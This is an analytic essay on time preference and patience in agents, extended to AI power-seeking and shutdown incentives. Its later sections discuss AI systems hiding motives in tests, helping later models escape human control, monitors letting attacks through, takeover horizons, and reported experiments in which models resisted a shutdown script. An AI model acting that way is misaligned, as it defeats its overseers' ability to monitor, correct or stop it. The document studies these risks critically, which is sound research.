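The agent with γ = 0.5 chooses the later sale nearly three times as often as the far more patient agent with γ = 0.9. It values the sooner sale about 27 times as highly as the later one, but both are so far away that they are worth little to it today (0.31 and 0.01 units). The difference between these values is small compared with the noise, so its choice is close to a coin toss. An observer who saw an agent choose the later sale 43 per cent of the time could not tell whether its discount factor was 0.5 or 0.957.

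Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens with all the usual discount functions when the two options give the same reward today and neither is better for every agent. It does not happen if the sooner reward is immediate and the choice involves only one later date. The value of the immediate reward then does not depend on γ, so a more patient agent waits more often.

The effect is small in ordinary experiments. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the choices of 253 Danes between 3,000 kroner in a month and a larger sum up to 25 months away. For these options, the frequency of patient choices would start to mislead only at yearly discount rates of 425 per cent or more, well above the estimated rate of about 27 per cent. But if both payments in one of these choices came about five years later, the threshold would fall to 24 per cent. The frequency of patient choices is therefore least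 reliable for distant rewards, which matter most for long-term preference.

Their solution is a random-parameter model, which puts the noise in the discount rate instead of in the values. The agent draws a rate near its usual one and applies it to both options. It chooses the later sale whenever the drawn rate is below the break-even rate, which is 3.7 per cent per day here. A more patient agent is always at least as likely as a less patient one to draw a rate below break-even. The last column of the table assumes the odds of choosing the later sale are (0.037/ρ)², where ρ is the agent's usual discount rate.

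### A preference drawn afresh

A random-parameter model also naturally describes the changeable agent, whose patience actually varies. In *Random Intertemporal Choice*, Lu and Saito (2018) develop a general version in which the agent keeps the same utility function but draws a whole discount function from a fixed distribution. The chance that it picks a plan is the chance of drawing a discount function that makes that plan the best available. The distribution can describe either a single agent whose patience fluctuates or a population of agents with different but stable preferences. Lu and Saito prove that an observer could recover the entire distribution from choices between pairs of plans alone, but would need to know the choice frequencies for every possible pair.

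A choice between 10 units today and 11 units today distinguishes a changeable agent from a noisy one. The changeable agent always takes the 11, because its discount function does not affect a choice between rewards that arrive at the same time. The noisy agent with λ = 1 takes the 10 about 27 per cent of the time.

Lu and Saito also extend the patience ordering to changeable agents. One agent is stochastically more patient than another if it chooses the later reward at least as often in every trade between two dates. This holds exactly when, for any two dates and any threshold, the first agent is at least as likely as the second to draw a discount function whose weight on the later date, divided by its weight on the earlier date, exceeds the threshold.

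However, an agent that is more patient in trades between two dates can be less willing to wait when choosing between longer plans. In an example from the same paper, one agent gives steps 0, 1 and 2 the weights 1, ½ and ½ half the time, and the weights 1, 1 and 0 the other half. A second agent is equally likely to use 1, ½ and 0 or 1, 1 and ½. The first is stochastically more patient. Both agents then choose between 1.25 units immediately and 1 unit at each of the next two steps. The first agent's weights on the two later steps always add up to 1, so it never waits. The second agent's weights on those steps add up to ½ or 1½, so it waits half the time. The second agent gives both later steps their higher weights on the same occasions, which helps it choose a plan that depends on both.

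An agent can also be time-inconsistent even if it chooses each option equally often when both are delayed by the same amount. Lu and Saito describe an agent whose weights may fall by 39 and 78 per cent on alternate steps, starting with either figure, or by amounts between these extremes. Delaying both options by one step reverses some of its preferences in one direction and an equal share in the other, so the frequency of each choice stays the same. Something similar can happen in groups. Lu and Saito cite a two-year field experiment by Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger, in which individuals' discounting changed but the distribution of discount factors across the group did not.

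An agent that draws a new discount function each day can make a patient plan on Monday and abandon it on Tuesday, even if every function it draws is exponential. Higashi, Hyogo and Takeoka (2009), in *Subjective random discounting and intertemporal choice*, model an agent that expects its own discount factors to change at random. Like the sophisticated hyperbolic agent, this agent may have reason, on a patient day, to restrict its later choices.

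### Patience about some things

How often a compartmentalised agent makes patient choices depends mostly on which choices it faces. Suppose a parent has a monthly discount factor of γ = 0.99 for decisions about a child's education and γ = 0.5 for everything else. If a tenth of the choices in a test are about education, the parent may appear patient 10 per cent of the time. If the experimenter doubled the number of questions about education, this figure would double, even though the parent's preferences had not changed.

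The parent is always patient about education and would save for the school fees every month. A changeable agent with the same overall score would save in some months and spend the money in others. To tell the two apart, we have to sort the choices by subject before averaging them. This is hard if we do not know where the agent draws the boundaries between subjects, since a parent might treat a school trip as education or as a holiday. A test with no education questions would also fail to detect the parent's patience.

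### A weak motive that is always present

The mixed agent combines two motives in a single discount function. Suppose that 99 per cent of its initial weight follows a steep exponential curve and 1 per cent follows a shallow one:

D(t) = 0.99 × 0.5^t + 0.01 × 0.99^t.

The table gives the total weight at several delays, how much of it comes from the 1 per cent part, and how much of a reward's weight remains after one more step of delay.

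| Step t | Total weight | Share from the 1% part | Kept over the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.0404 | 24% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.0171 | 55% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 0.0082 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The long-term part supplies most of the weight from step 7 on, because the other part halves at every step. The long-term part would eventually supply most of the weight with any positive initial share. With one ten-billionth of the initial weight, it would do so from step 34 on.

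In a related result about public policy, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that if we are unsure which of several discount rates is correct, we should discount the very distant future at close to the lowest of them. The result depends on averaging the weights that the rates give to a future reward, not the rates themselves. The two motives here have discount rates of 100 per cent and about 1 per cent per step, so their weighted average is about 99 per cent. At that rate, a reward 20 steps away would keep about one millionth of its weight. If we average the two motives' weights instead, the reward keeps 0.8 per cent, almost 8,000 times as much.

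The 1 per cent part raises the half-life, rounded up to whole steps, only from one step to two, but it raises the effective horizon, with ε = 0.01, from 7 steps to 350. A test that used only short delays could easily miss the long-term motive.

Combining motives also makes preferences time-inconsistent. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, illustrate this with a couple who choose whatever gives the greatest total value to both. Their daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, and each would be consistent alone. Together, they prefer 10 units today to 15 tomorrow, since the immediate reward is worth 20 to them in total and the later one 19.5. If both rewards come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the larger reward.

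Jackson and Yariv prove that a group's preferences are time-inconsistent whenever they are formed by adding up the preferences of members with different discount factors, using fixed positive weights. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at delay t is 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic function with k = 1. They suggest that an individual might be inconsistent for the same reason, because several motives with different discount factors influence each choice. In their experiments, people chose rewards on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners made time-inconsistent choices that favoured the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

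The mixed agent behaves in the same way. If it can have 10 units on day 20 or 15 on day 25, it plans to wait, because the later reward is worth 0.117 today and the sooner one 0.082. But on day 20, the later reward is worth only 0.61 and the sooner one is worth 10, so the agent takes the sooner one.

This reversal depends on the agent giving its long-term motive the same 1 per cent share every day. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, point out that a group can be time-consistent if it changes the weights on its members over time. At each step, it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If the mixed agent did this with its motives, the long-term motive's share would rise from 1 per cent to 55 per cent after seven steps and to 90 per cent after ten. The agent would then wait on day 20 as planned.

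The weights change because the agent still judges the future by its original standard. The short-term motive had a large weight at first because it concerned the first few steps, which are now over. An agent that keeps its first plan therefore becomes mostly long-term, while one that returns to the original weights every day remains mostly short-term and keeps abandoning its plans. We cannot tell from the discount function on day 0 which of these will happen.

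### Blending and alternation

The mixed agent combines its motives in every choice. A changeable agent might instead act on one motive at a time, using γ = 0.5 on 99 per cent of occasions and γ = 0.99 on the other 1 per cent. On average, it would value any plan the same as the mixed agent does, but it would often choose differently.

Suppose an agent loses 0.1 units at each of a project's 50 steps and then gains 100 units. If it misses a step, the project fails. At the start, the mixed agent values the final gain at 0.61 units and the losses at 0.24 in total, so it begins. At each later step, the gain is closer and fewer losses remain, so it has even more reason to continue. It completes the project every time, even though it always gives the long-term motive only a 1 per cent share.

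The alternating agent will almost certainly fail. When it uses γ = 0.5, it continues the project only if the prize is at most eight steps away. To reach the prize, it would therefore have to draw γ = 0.99 on each of the first 42 steps, which has a probability of 10⁻⁸⁴.

Now suppose both agents can pay 5 units today to receive 1 unit at every step from step 10 on, forever. The mixed agent values these payments at 0.91 units and refuses every time. The alternating agent also refuses when it uses γ = 0.5. But on the 1 per cent of occasions when it uses γ = 0.99, it values them at 90 units and accepts.

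A blended motive therefore affects every choice in which long-term benefits require a small enough sacrifice, and no others. An alternating motive affects few choices but can sometimes lead the agent to make a large sacrifice. To predict the effects of a weak long-term motive, we need to know both how strong it is and how the agent combines it with its other motives.

### Long projects and single chances

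An agent that nearly always favours the long term may still fail to finish a long project. Suppose a project requires 50 long-term choices in a row, and the agent makes each one with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. To have an even chance of finishing, it would need to make each choice with a probability of about 98.6 per cent, and to have a 95 per cent chance, about 99.9 per cent.

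These figures assume that one lapse ruins the project, as it does when someone is trying to keep a secret. Some projects allow for lapses, such as training for a marathon, where a runner can miss a few runs. If a project still succeeds after up to ten lapses in 50 steps, an agent that is 90 per cent reliable at each step completes it about 99 per cent of the time.

Even an occasional preference for the long term can have lasting effects if the agent cannot easily undo a single long-term choice, or would not bother to when it is less patient later. An agent that makes such a choice only 1 per cent of the time will do so at least once in 300 independent chances with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. For example, a person who usually spends every spare pound might sign up for a pension on one unusually prudent afternoon, and the payments would then continue automatically.

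Both results assume that the agent draws its discount function independently for each choice. If the same preference lasts for many choices, a long project is more likely to succeed, but an agent that is rarely patient is less likely to act even once. For example, if each draw lasts for ten choices, the 90 per cent agent needs only five patient draws to complete the strict 50-step project, and succeeds 59 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent agent gets only 30 draws in 300 chances, so its chance of acting at least once falls to 26 per cent. If each agent drew only once for the whole period, these probabilities would be 90 per cent and 1 per cent.

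Whether a compartmentalised agent completes a project depends on whether all the steps fall in the same area. The parent who saves reliably for education can complete a 50-month savings plan, but might fail if the plan also required one sacrifice that felt like a household expense. How often the parent makes patient choices overall would not help us predict either result.

### Slight long-term motives in AI systems

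Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers what a small long-term motive would do in an AI system whose main goal is short-term. These systems pursue whatever leads training to select them, such as a high reward on the current task, but also place a small weight on ambitious long-term goals. The analysis is theoretical, and its predictions mostly match those for a blended motive.

One of its examples is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a system control of its own training process inside an isolated environment. A system that wants immediate reward should set its reward to the maximum, even though this reveals its motives and may stop the developers from deploying it. A long-term motive would give the system a reason to decline the offer and stay hidden, but a small one would probably not outweigh such a large immediate gain. The test should therefore still work if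 the system believes the offer.

The result could be different when the system can help later models escape human control without losing any reward itself. If it is unlikely to be caught, or would be caught only much later, the short-term motive gives it little reason to refrain, so a small long-term motive might decide what it does. Redwood Research makes a similar prediction about a system that monitors other AI systems and is confident that nobody will notice if it lets an attack through.

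Carlsmith makes a compatible point about when an AI system would seek power. Only part of its motivational system needs to care about sufficiently distant consequences, but whether the system seeks power depends on all its motives and options. A small motive to help people could also be decisive. In Redwood Research's account, a system with such a motive might do better safety research once it believed it was no longer in training and nobody was about to modify it.

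A small long-term motive might also become stronger. An essay from Redwood Research suggests that a system reflecting on its goals could end up favouring the long-term ones, because a short-term goal, such as getting reward now, gives the system less reason to preserve that goal. The essay also describes a system that has already secured most of the short-term influence it wants, so its remaining choices depend more on its long-term goals. Both possibilities are speculative. The essay notes that changing one's motives also has immediate consequences, so short-term motives may affect the outcome too.

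### A difference of degree or of kind?

For most of these agents, occasional and consistent preference for the long term differ only in degree. We can raise the mixed agent's long-term share from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, or the changeable agent's chance of drawing γ = 0.99, in steps as small as we like, so there is no point at which the agent suddenly switches from occasionally to consistently favouring the long term. The noisy agent's preference doesn't need to change, since the agent becomes consistent once it stops making mistakes.

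This description fits the compartmentalised agent less well, because that agent is fully patient about some things and impatient about others. Calling it slightly patient overall would describe none of its choices. Counting the areas in which it is patient would measure how widely its patience applies, not how strong it is.

One argument for a difference in kind is that a consistent agent can carry out plans that an occasional one cannot, because both it and others can rely on its later choices. A builder who turns up on 90 per cent of days may be useless for a job that needs someone every day, however sincerely the builder wants to finish it. But this difference also develops gradually. The chance of completing all 50 steps of a plan rises steeply, but without a sudden jump, from 0.5 per cent to 95 per cent as reliability at each step rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent. The difference also shrinks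 or disappears if the project allows enough lapses.

Jackson and Yariv proved that any fixed blend of different discount factors will reverse some preference, even if 99.99 per cent of the weight is on one of them, whereas a single exponential discount function never does. This appears to provide a sharper boundary, but a reversal that occurs only when two options are almost equally good is a weak basis for saying that two agents differ in kind. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that a nearly consistent agent loses little by its original standard.

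A deeper objection is that a changeable agent may have no lasting preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* notes that an agent may be so fragmented over time that it has no large-scale, ongoing concerns. Inconsistent choices may then be unavoidable, and it makes little sense to say that the agent is failing to pursue its long-term goals. If an agent draws a new discount function at every step and nothing carries over, it might be better described as a series of short-lived agents, a few of which happen to be patient. By contrast, a person who is usually impatient but regrets it, makes resolutions and sometimes keeps them has a concern for the long term that persists between the patient choices.

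The case for a difference in kind is stronger when we compare occasional long-term preference with none. A mixed agent with any positive long-term share eventually discounts distant rewards almost as slowly as its most patient part. An agent with any fixed positive probability of acting for the long term at each opportunity will almost certainly do so at least once, given enough independent opportunities. Neither is true when the share or the probability is zero. How much this matters depends on how many opportunities the agent has. If the probability is one in a million at each opportunity, the agent has about a 0.03 per cent chance of acting for the long term at least once in 300 opportunities, and about a 63 per cent chance in a million.

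## How the preference horizon affects resource-seeking and resistance to shutdown

Money, information and computing power help with almost any goal, and an agent can pursue a goal only while it is running. Many alignment researchers therefore expect agents with very different goals to gather resources and avoid shutdown, a pattern they call instrumental convergence. Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown are both ways of seeking power, meaning the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes.

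An agent normally has to put time and effort into gaining power before it benefits. While it is raising money or copying itself to other computers, it is not doing whatever it wants the money and computers for. It therefore has reason to seek power only if the benefits come at dates it cares about and outweigh the early losses after discounting. Even then, other motives, such as an aversion to deceiving people, may hold it back.

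Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, concludes that "long term goals are needed for danger". For example, someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess should not spend the game gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. Grace also doubts that long-term goals will be common in AI systems. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little incentive to train systems with very long-term goals. It is also unclear whether training for short-term goals would accidentally produce long-term ones.

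### A threshold for investing

Suppose an agent can pay 1 unit now to receive an extra 0.02 units at every later step, forever. If it discounts exponentially, the later gains are worth

0.02·(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.02·γ/(1 − γ).

The agent should pay if this is greater than 1. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 0.02γ > 1 − γ, so 1.02γ > 1 and

γ > 1/1.02, or about 0.98.

Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit now to gain 0.02 units at every later step, indefinitely. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 values those gains at 1.98 units and invests, while one with γ = 0.95 values them at 0.38 units and declines. The investment returns 2 per cent per step, so it attracts only agents whose discount rate is below 2 per cent per step.

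Delaying the gains raises the threshold, so γ must exceed about 0.989 if the first 0.02 units arrive at step 51 instead of step 1. In the original case, where gains start at step 1, an agent with a fixed cut-off must care about at least 51 later steps to make the investment. The hyperbolic agent with k = 1 would accept any initial loss, because the sum of its later weights is infinite. If it ran for a finite number of steps, however, it would need about 8 × 10²¹ of them before the discounted gains made up for an initial loss of 1 unit.

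Reinvestment makes the threshold more important. If the agent can let its resources grow by 2 per cent per step and spend them at any time, a unit saved for t steps and then spent is worth (1.02γ)^t today. With γ = 0.95, this value shrinks the longer the agent waits, so the agent spends everything immediately. With γ = 0.99, it grows, reaching 2.65 after 100 steps, so the agent keeps accumulating and never spends. Real agents would probably stop accumulating at some point, since returns fall and extra resources become less useful, but a small difference in patience can still determine whether an agent consumes what it has or keeps gathering more.

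### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known formal results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Turner, Smith and colleagues consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward that depends only on its current state, and always follows the best policy. A state's power is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

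The theorems use "most reward functions" in a special sense. Reshuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every such set, at least as many members support the claim as contradict it.

One theorem by Turner and colleagues applies at every γ from 0 to 1. It shows that keeping more options open tends to be optimal, but only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, including the time at which the agent reaches each state. They call this condition hard to satisfy. Their main theorem applies to many more environments but assumes that the agent maximises average reward, which they treat as the case γ = 1. Such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state where it would stay forever, such as shutdown, if it could end up in others instead. In Pac-Man,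 for example, most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the game's usual score, make it optimal not to run into a ghost.

They prove less about agents with γ just below 1. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that gives the agent more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But they leave to future work whether that action then tends to be optimal. They only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

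A small example shows how the discount factor matters. An agent can shut down, which puts it in one state forever, or walk along a corridor of d states to nine rooms and stay in whichever it likes best. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If we scale values so that a constant reward of r is worth r, shutting down is worth the reward of the shutdown state. Carrying on is worth a weighted average, in which the corridor has a weight of 1 − γ^d and the best room has a weight of γ^d. The average corridor reward is 0.5 and the best of nine rooms averages 0.9, so the chance that carrying on is better is

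0.5·(1 − γ^d) + 0.9·γ^d = 0.5 + 0.4·γ^d.

| Discount factor γ | Corridor of 1 state | 10 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 64% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 86% | 65% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 90% | 86% |

As γ approaches 1, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown approaches 90 per cent for any length of corridor, because nine of the ten states where it can stay forever are rooms. A myopic agent is as likely to shut down as not. Turner and colleagues make the same point about γ = 0, where the agent considers only the next state's reward, so later options make no difference. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how patient the agent is relative to the time it takes to reach the rooms. An agent with γ = 0.9 usually avoids shutdown if the rooms are one step away but is indifferent on average if they are 100 steps away.

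Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a related theorem about trained agents, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They assume that training determines how an agent behaves in the states it visited during training, and that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with that behaviour. The agent then reaches an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or continue. If a reward function favours shutting down, we can swap the rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can keep returning to. They prove that if γ is high enough, shutting down is no longer optimal after the swap.

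How high γ must be for the agent to avoid shutdown depends on the other rewards. Suppose the swap leaves shutdown with a reward of 0.2 per step and the other state with 1, but the agent needs ten unrewarded steps to reach that other state. It then continues only if γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.2, which means γ must be above about 0.85. The swapped reward function is as likely as the original under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, so shutdown-avoiding agents should be at least as common as shutdown-favouring ones in this setting. They become far more common when there are more states like the other state.

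### Paying to influence a shutdown button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. An agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. As Thorstad presents the first theorem, it makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
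- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between prospects that it finds equally good.
- It plans ahead by predicting what it would choose at the next step.
- It does not care what it did to the button, only what happens as a result.

Under the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. The theorem does not need a discount factor because, under the sixth assumption, the agent loses nothing by the tampering itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises the three theorems as showing that agents often try to influence the button even when they must give something up to do so, and that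 patience can strengthen this incentive.

We can calculate the effect of patience for an exponential agent. Suppose it gains 1 unit at every later step if it keeps running and nothing if it shuts down. There is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button now, which the agent can reduce to 10 per cent. The most it would pay to do this is

0.4·(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.4·γ/(1 − γ).

This is 0.4 units for γ = 0.5, 3.6 for γ = 0.9 and 39.6 for γ = 0.99. A completely myopic agent would give up nothing.

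The most an agent will give up for later gains could serve as a measure of its patience. If an agent will give up at most 39.6 units to gain 0.4 units at every later step, it gives those steps a total weight of 39.6/0.4 = 99, so γ/(1 − γ) is 99 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An experimenter could measure patience the same way with investments. An agent that will invest at most 1 unit for a return of 0.02 units at every later step gives those steps a total weight of 50, and one that will invest at most 2 units gives them a total weight of 100.

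The agent with a fixed cut-off at 100 steps would also give up at most 39.6 units, because it has the same total weight. To distinguish the two, the experimenter could offer protection that lasts until a certain step, then extend it one step at a time. The extra amount the agent will give up for each added step, divided by 0.4, is that step's weight.

This measure works only if we know what the agent believes about the button and how much it gains by running. Two agents with the same γ would give up different amounts to avoid shutdown if one expected to achieve twice as much. An agent with a strong aversion to tampering might give up nothing, however patient it was. An agent that valued survival for its own sake might give up a great deal just to keep running until tomorrow.

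### When patience favours shutdown

More patient agents will sacrifice more to keep running only if running remains worthwhile. If continuing to run would do some good soon but more harm later, a patient agent may want to shut down when an impatient one does not.

Thorstad's main objection to using Thornley's theorem as an argument about catastrophic risk is that a request to shut down carries information. If people urgently ask a system to stop, it should become more confident that continuing would do serious harm. Thorstad compares this with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. We cannot infer what the dog will prefer after the request from what it preferred before.

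Patience can make an agent easier to stop. Suppose a system concludes from a shutdown request that, if it continues, it will do 1 unit of good at each of the next ten steps and 2 units of harm at every step after that. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the good is worth 3.6 units today and the harm 0.9, so the system would still give up some value to avoid shutdown. With γ = 0.95, the good is worth 7.6 units and the harm 22.8, so the system would give up some value to ensure its own shutdown.

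Warning a system about harm helps only if the system believes the warning and cares about the harm. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train agents that always do what people want. Thorstad accepts this but replies that causing a catastrophe after people have emphatically warned against it takes much more than occasional disobedience.

Training can also make an agent patient without giving it a reason to prolong its own operation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's work, trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. In small grid worlds, these agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, while choosing almost at random between shorter and longer histories. Such an agent could give up a coin now to collect two later in the same history, but it would not give one up to make that history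 longer.

Thorstad objects that this can make agents much less useful. In one example, an agent has two steps but can press a button to get three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both available coins, whereas Cullen and colleagues' agent would press it only about half the time, even if the extra steps gave access to a thousand coins. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown when it matters.

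### What counting reward functions can predict

Some alignment researchers argue that results about "most" goals do not apply to agents with short-term goals. They consider goals that rank whole histories of the world. Nearly all such rankings depend partly on what happens late in the history, so reshuffling a short-term ranking usually produces a long-term one. Even if most reshuffled rankings favour seeking power, we learn little about the original short-term agent.

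Power-seeking arguments can fail for short-term agents because these agents do not value the later outcomes that power would help them control. The arguments can also fail for agents that care about their own conduct, because such agents may value something that power over outcomes does not provide. For example, a farmer who refuses to sell on Sundays for religious reasons values not having made the sale.

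The argument about short-term agents does not fully apply to Turner and colleagues' setting, because reshuffling the rewards leaves γ unchanged. A short-term agent stays short-term but wants different things, and its tendency to keep options open weakens gradually as the options become more distant, as in the corridor example. But the theorems count how many reward functions favour an action, not how strongly. A short-term agent might therefore keep its options open when doing so sacrifices no reward, yet refuse to give up even a small reward to keep them.

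*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) objects that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than choosing at random, so we cannot work out how likely they are to fail by counting the bad alternatives. Someone who sees an old lady in need of help could rob, insult or ignore her, but a decent person is not likely to choose a bad option just because there are more bad options than good ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that we can infer little about how an agent will behave under its actual value function from how it would behave under most reshuffled ones.

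In one example, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. By the same reasoning as before, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. In the corridor example, if Dreamland had 91 states and there were still nine rooms, a perfectly patient agent would choose a room only 9 per cent of the time. Either designers can solve the problem by adding many trivial states, or a sensible agent would see that these states are nearly identical and value them about equally. In the second case, counting states is no longer enough, because we also need to know what the agent values.

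This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behaviour from the number of states alone. It does not affect the threshold calculation, which assumes a particular gain and tests whether the agent is patient enough to give something up for it. Thorstad also points out that a small incentive to keep options open is far from an incentive to disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad finds money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank, even without any risk of getting caught.

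Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. The agent has a utility function over final outcomes, rather than rewards at successive steps, and chooses between options that lead to different sets of lotteries. If one option lets the agent improve on every lottery the other offers, whatever its goals, then almost any agent will choose the first option and accept some small risk to get it.

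Many options cannot be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally prefers the first option, while one that likes only a single outcome prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

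The ranking problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because with that power it could bring about whatever it wanted. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be less informative in a world like today's, where even powerful individuals face rivals and seeking more power is risky.

Tarsney's framework has no discounting, and it excludes agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, on the grounds that they have no real goals. It therefore excludes an agent that cares about nothing after Friday if the available outcomes differ only in what happens after Friday. This agent would get nothing it wants from even absolute power over the following century.

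### When power comes quickly

The faster an agent can gain and use power, the shorter the horizon it needs to have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* says that an attempt to take over the world is rational only if the AI cares about consequences far enough ahead for the takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to help bring them about. A system that wants only to deliver coffee within five minutes has no reason to take over the world if doing so would take longer than that.

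Suppose an agent receives 1 unit per step, but can give this up for T steps to gain power and then receive G units per step forever. Its ordinary income is worth 1/(1 − γ) today, and the income from gaining power is worth γ^T·G/(1 − γ). It therefore seeks power if G is greater than 1/γ^T. The table shows how many times its ordinary income the agent would have to receive after gaining power to make up for the T steps without income.

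| Steps to gain power | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.05 | 1.005 |
| 50 | 194 | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| 200 | 1.4 billion | 7.5 | 1.2 |

The agent with γ = 0.9 would refuse the investment that costs 1 unit and returns 0.02 units per step, but it would give up five steps of income to double its income afterwards. To justify giving up those five steps, its later income would have to be at least 1.7 times its ordinary income, or 3.4 times if the attempt had only a 50 per cent chance of success and failure left it with nothing. For a plan that takes 200 steps, almost no realistic gain would be enough.

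A system that cares about the next year could have reason to attempt a takeover that would take a month, so Grace's claim is too broad if "long-term" means decades or centuries. Carlsmith still expects many takeover plans to require a fair amount of patience, and considers this requirement a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk. Developers may want systems that can make money over the next year, which gives some reason to expect those systems to care about the next year. The classic arguments often assume that systems will care about the whole future of the universe, and this incentive does not show that they will.

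Even with a long enough horizon, an agent may prefer what it already has. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip again and again, but it would take a month of hacking and construction away from home. They would probably make the paperclip, accept a slight doubt about whether it exists, and stay with their family.

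Avoiding shutdown may take even less patience, because the agent may need only a few more minutes to finish its current task. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, managed to continue to later problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A model whose only goal was to finish the problems would have had reason to do this, even if it had no preferences about what happened afterwards.

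The models may also have misunderstood what the experimenters wanted. When Schlatter and colleagues told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them also eliminated resistance, although this should have given a model that cared about its own long-term future a reason to resist.

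## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a preference horizon

A myopic agent may pass up an immediate reward because it likes waiting, although an experimenter who sees this choice will usually conclude that the agent cares about a later reward. For any patient agent in a single environment, we can construct a myopic agent that makes exactly the same choices, so no amount of observation in that environment can distinguish the two.

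### A myopic copy of a patient agent

The construction uses the patient agent's optimal action values, written Q*. For a state s and an action a, Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and makes the best possible choice at every later step. If R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value, then

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)],

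where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. In every state, the patient agent picks the action with the highest Q*.

Now take a second agent with γ = 0, and let its immediate reward for action a in state s be the number Q*(s, a). Because it ignores everything later, its own action values are

Q*(s, a) + 0 = Q*(s, a).

The two agents therefore rank the actions identically in every state and make the same choices. If both choose with noise that depends only on these values, they also make the same mistakes equally often.

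The same method works for any other discount factor γ′ below 1. If we give the second agent the reward Q*(s, a) − γ′ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)], its optimal action values are again Q*. Every such discount factor therefore fits the patient agent's behaviour if we can choose the reward freely.

Suppose a farmer has an unripe crop that would sell for 10 units. After one five-day step, the crop is ripe and would sell for 15 from then on. The farmer's discount factor is γ = 0.95 per day, or 0.774 per step. The three states are an unripe crop, a ripe crop and no crop.

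| State | Action | Payment | Patient farmer's Q* | Myopic copy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unripe crop | sell | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unripe crop | keep | 0 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Ripe crop | sell | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ripe crop | keep | 0 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| No crop | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patient farmer and the myopic farmer both keep the unripe crop and sell the ripe one. The patient farmer keeps the unripe crop in order to sell it later. The myopic farmer never thinks about the next step, but enjoys having a crop in the barn more than selling it unripe, and enjoys selling it ripe even more.

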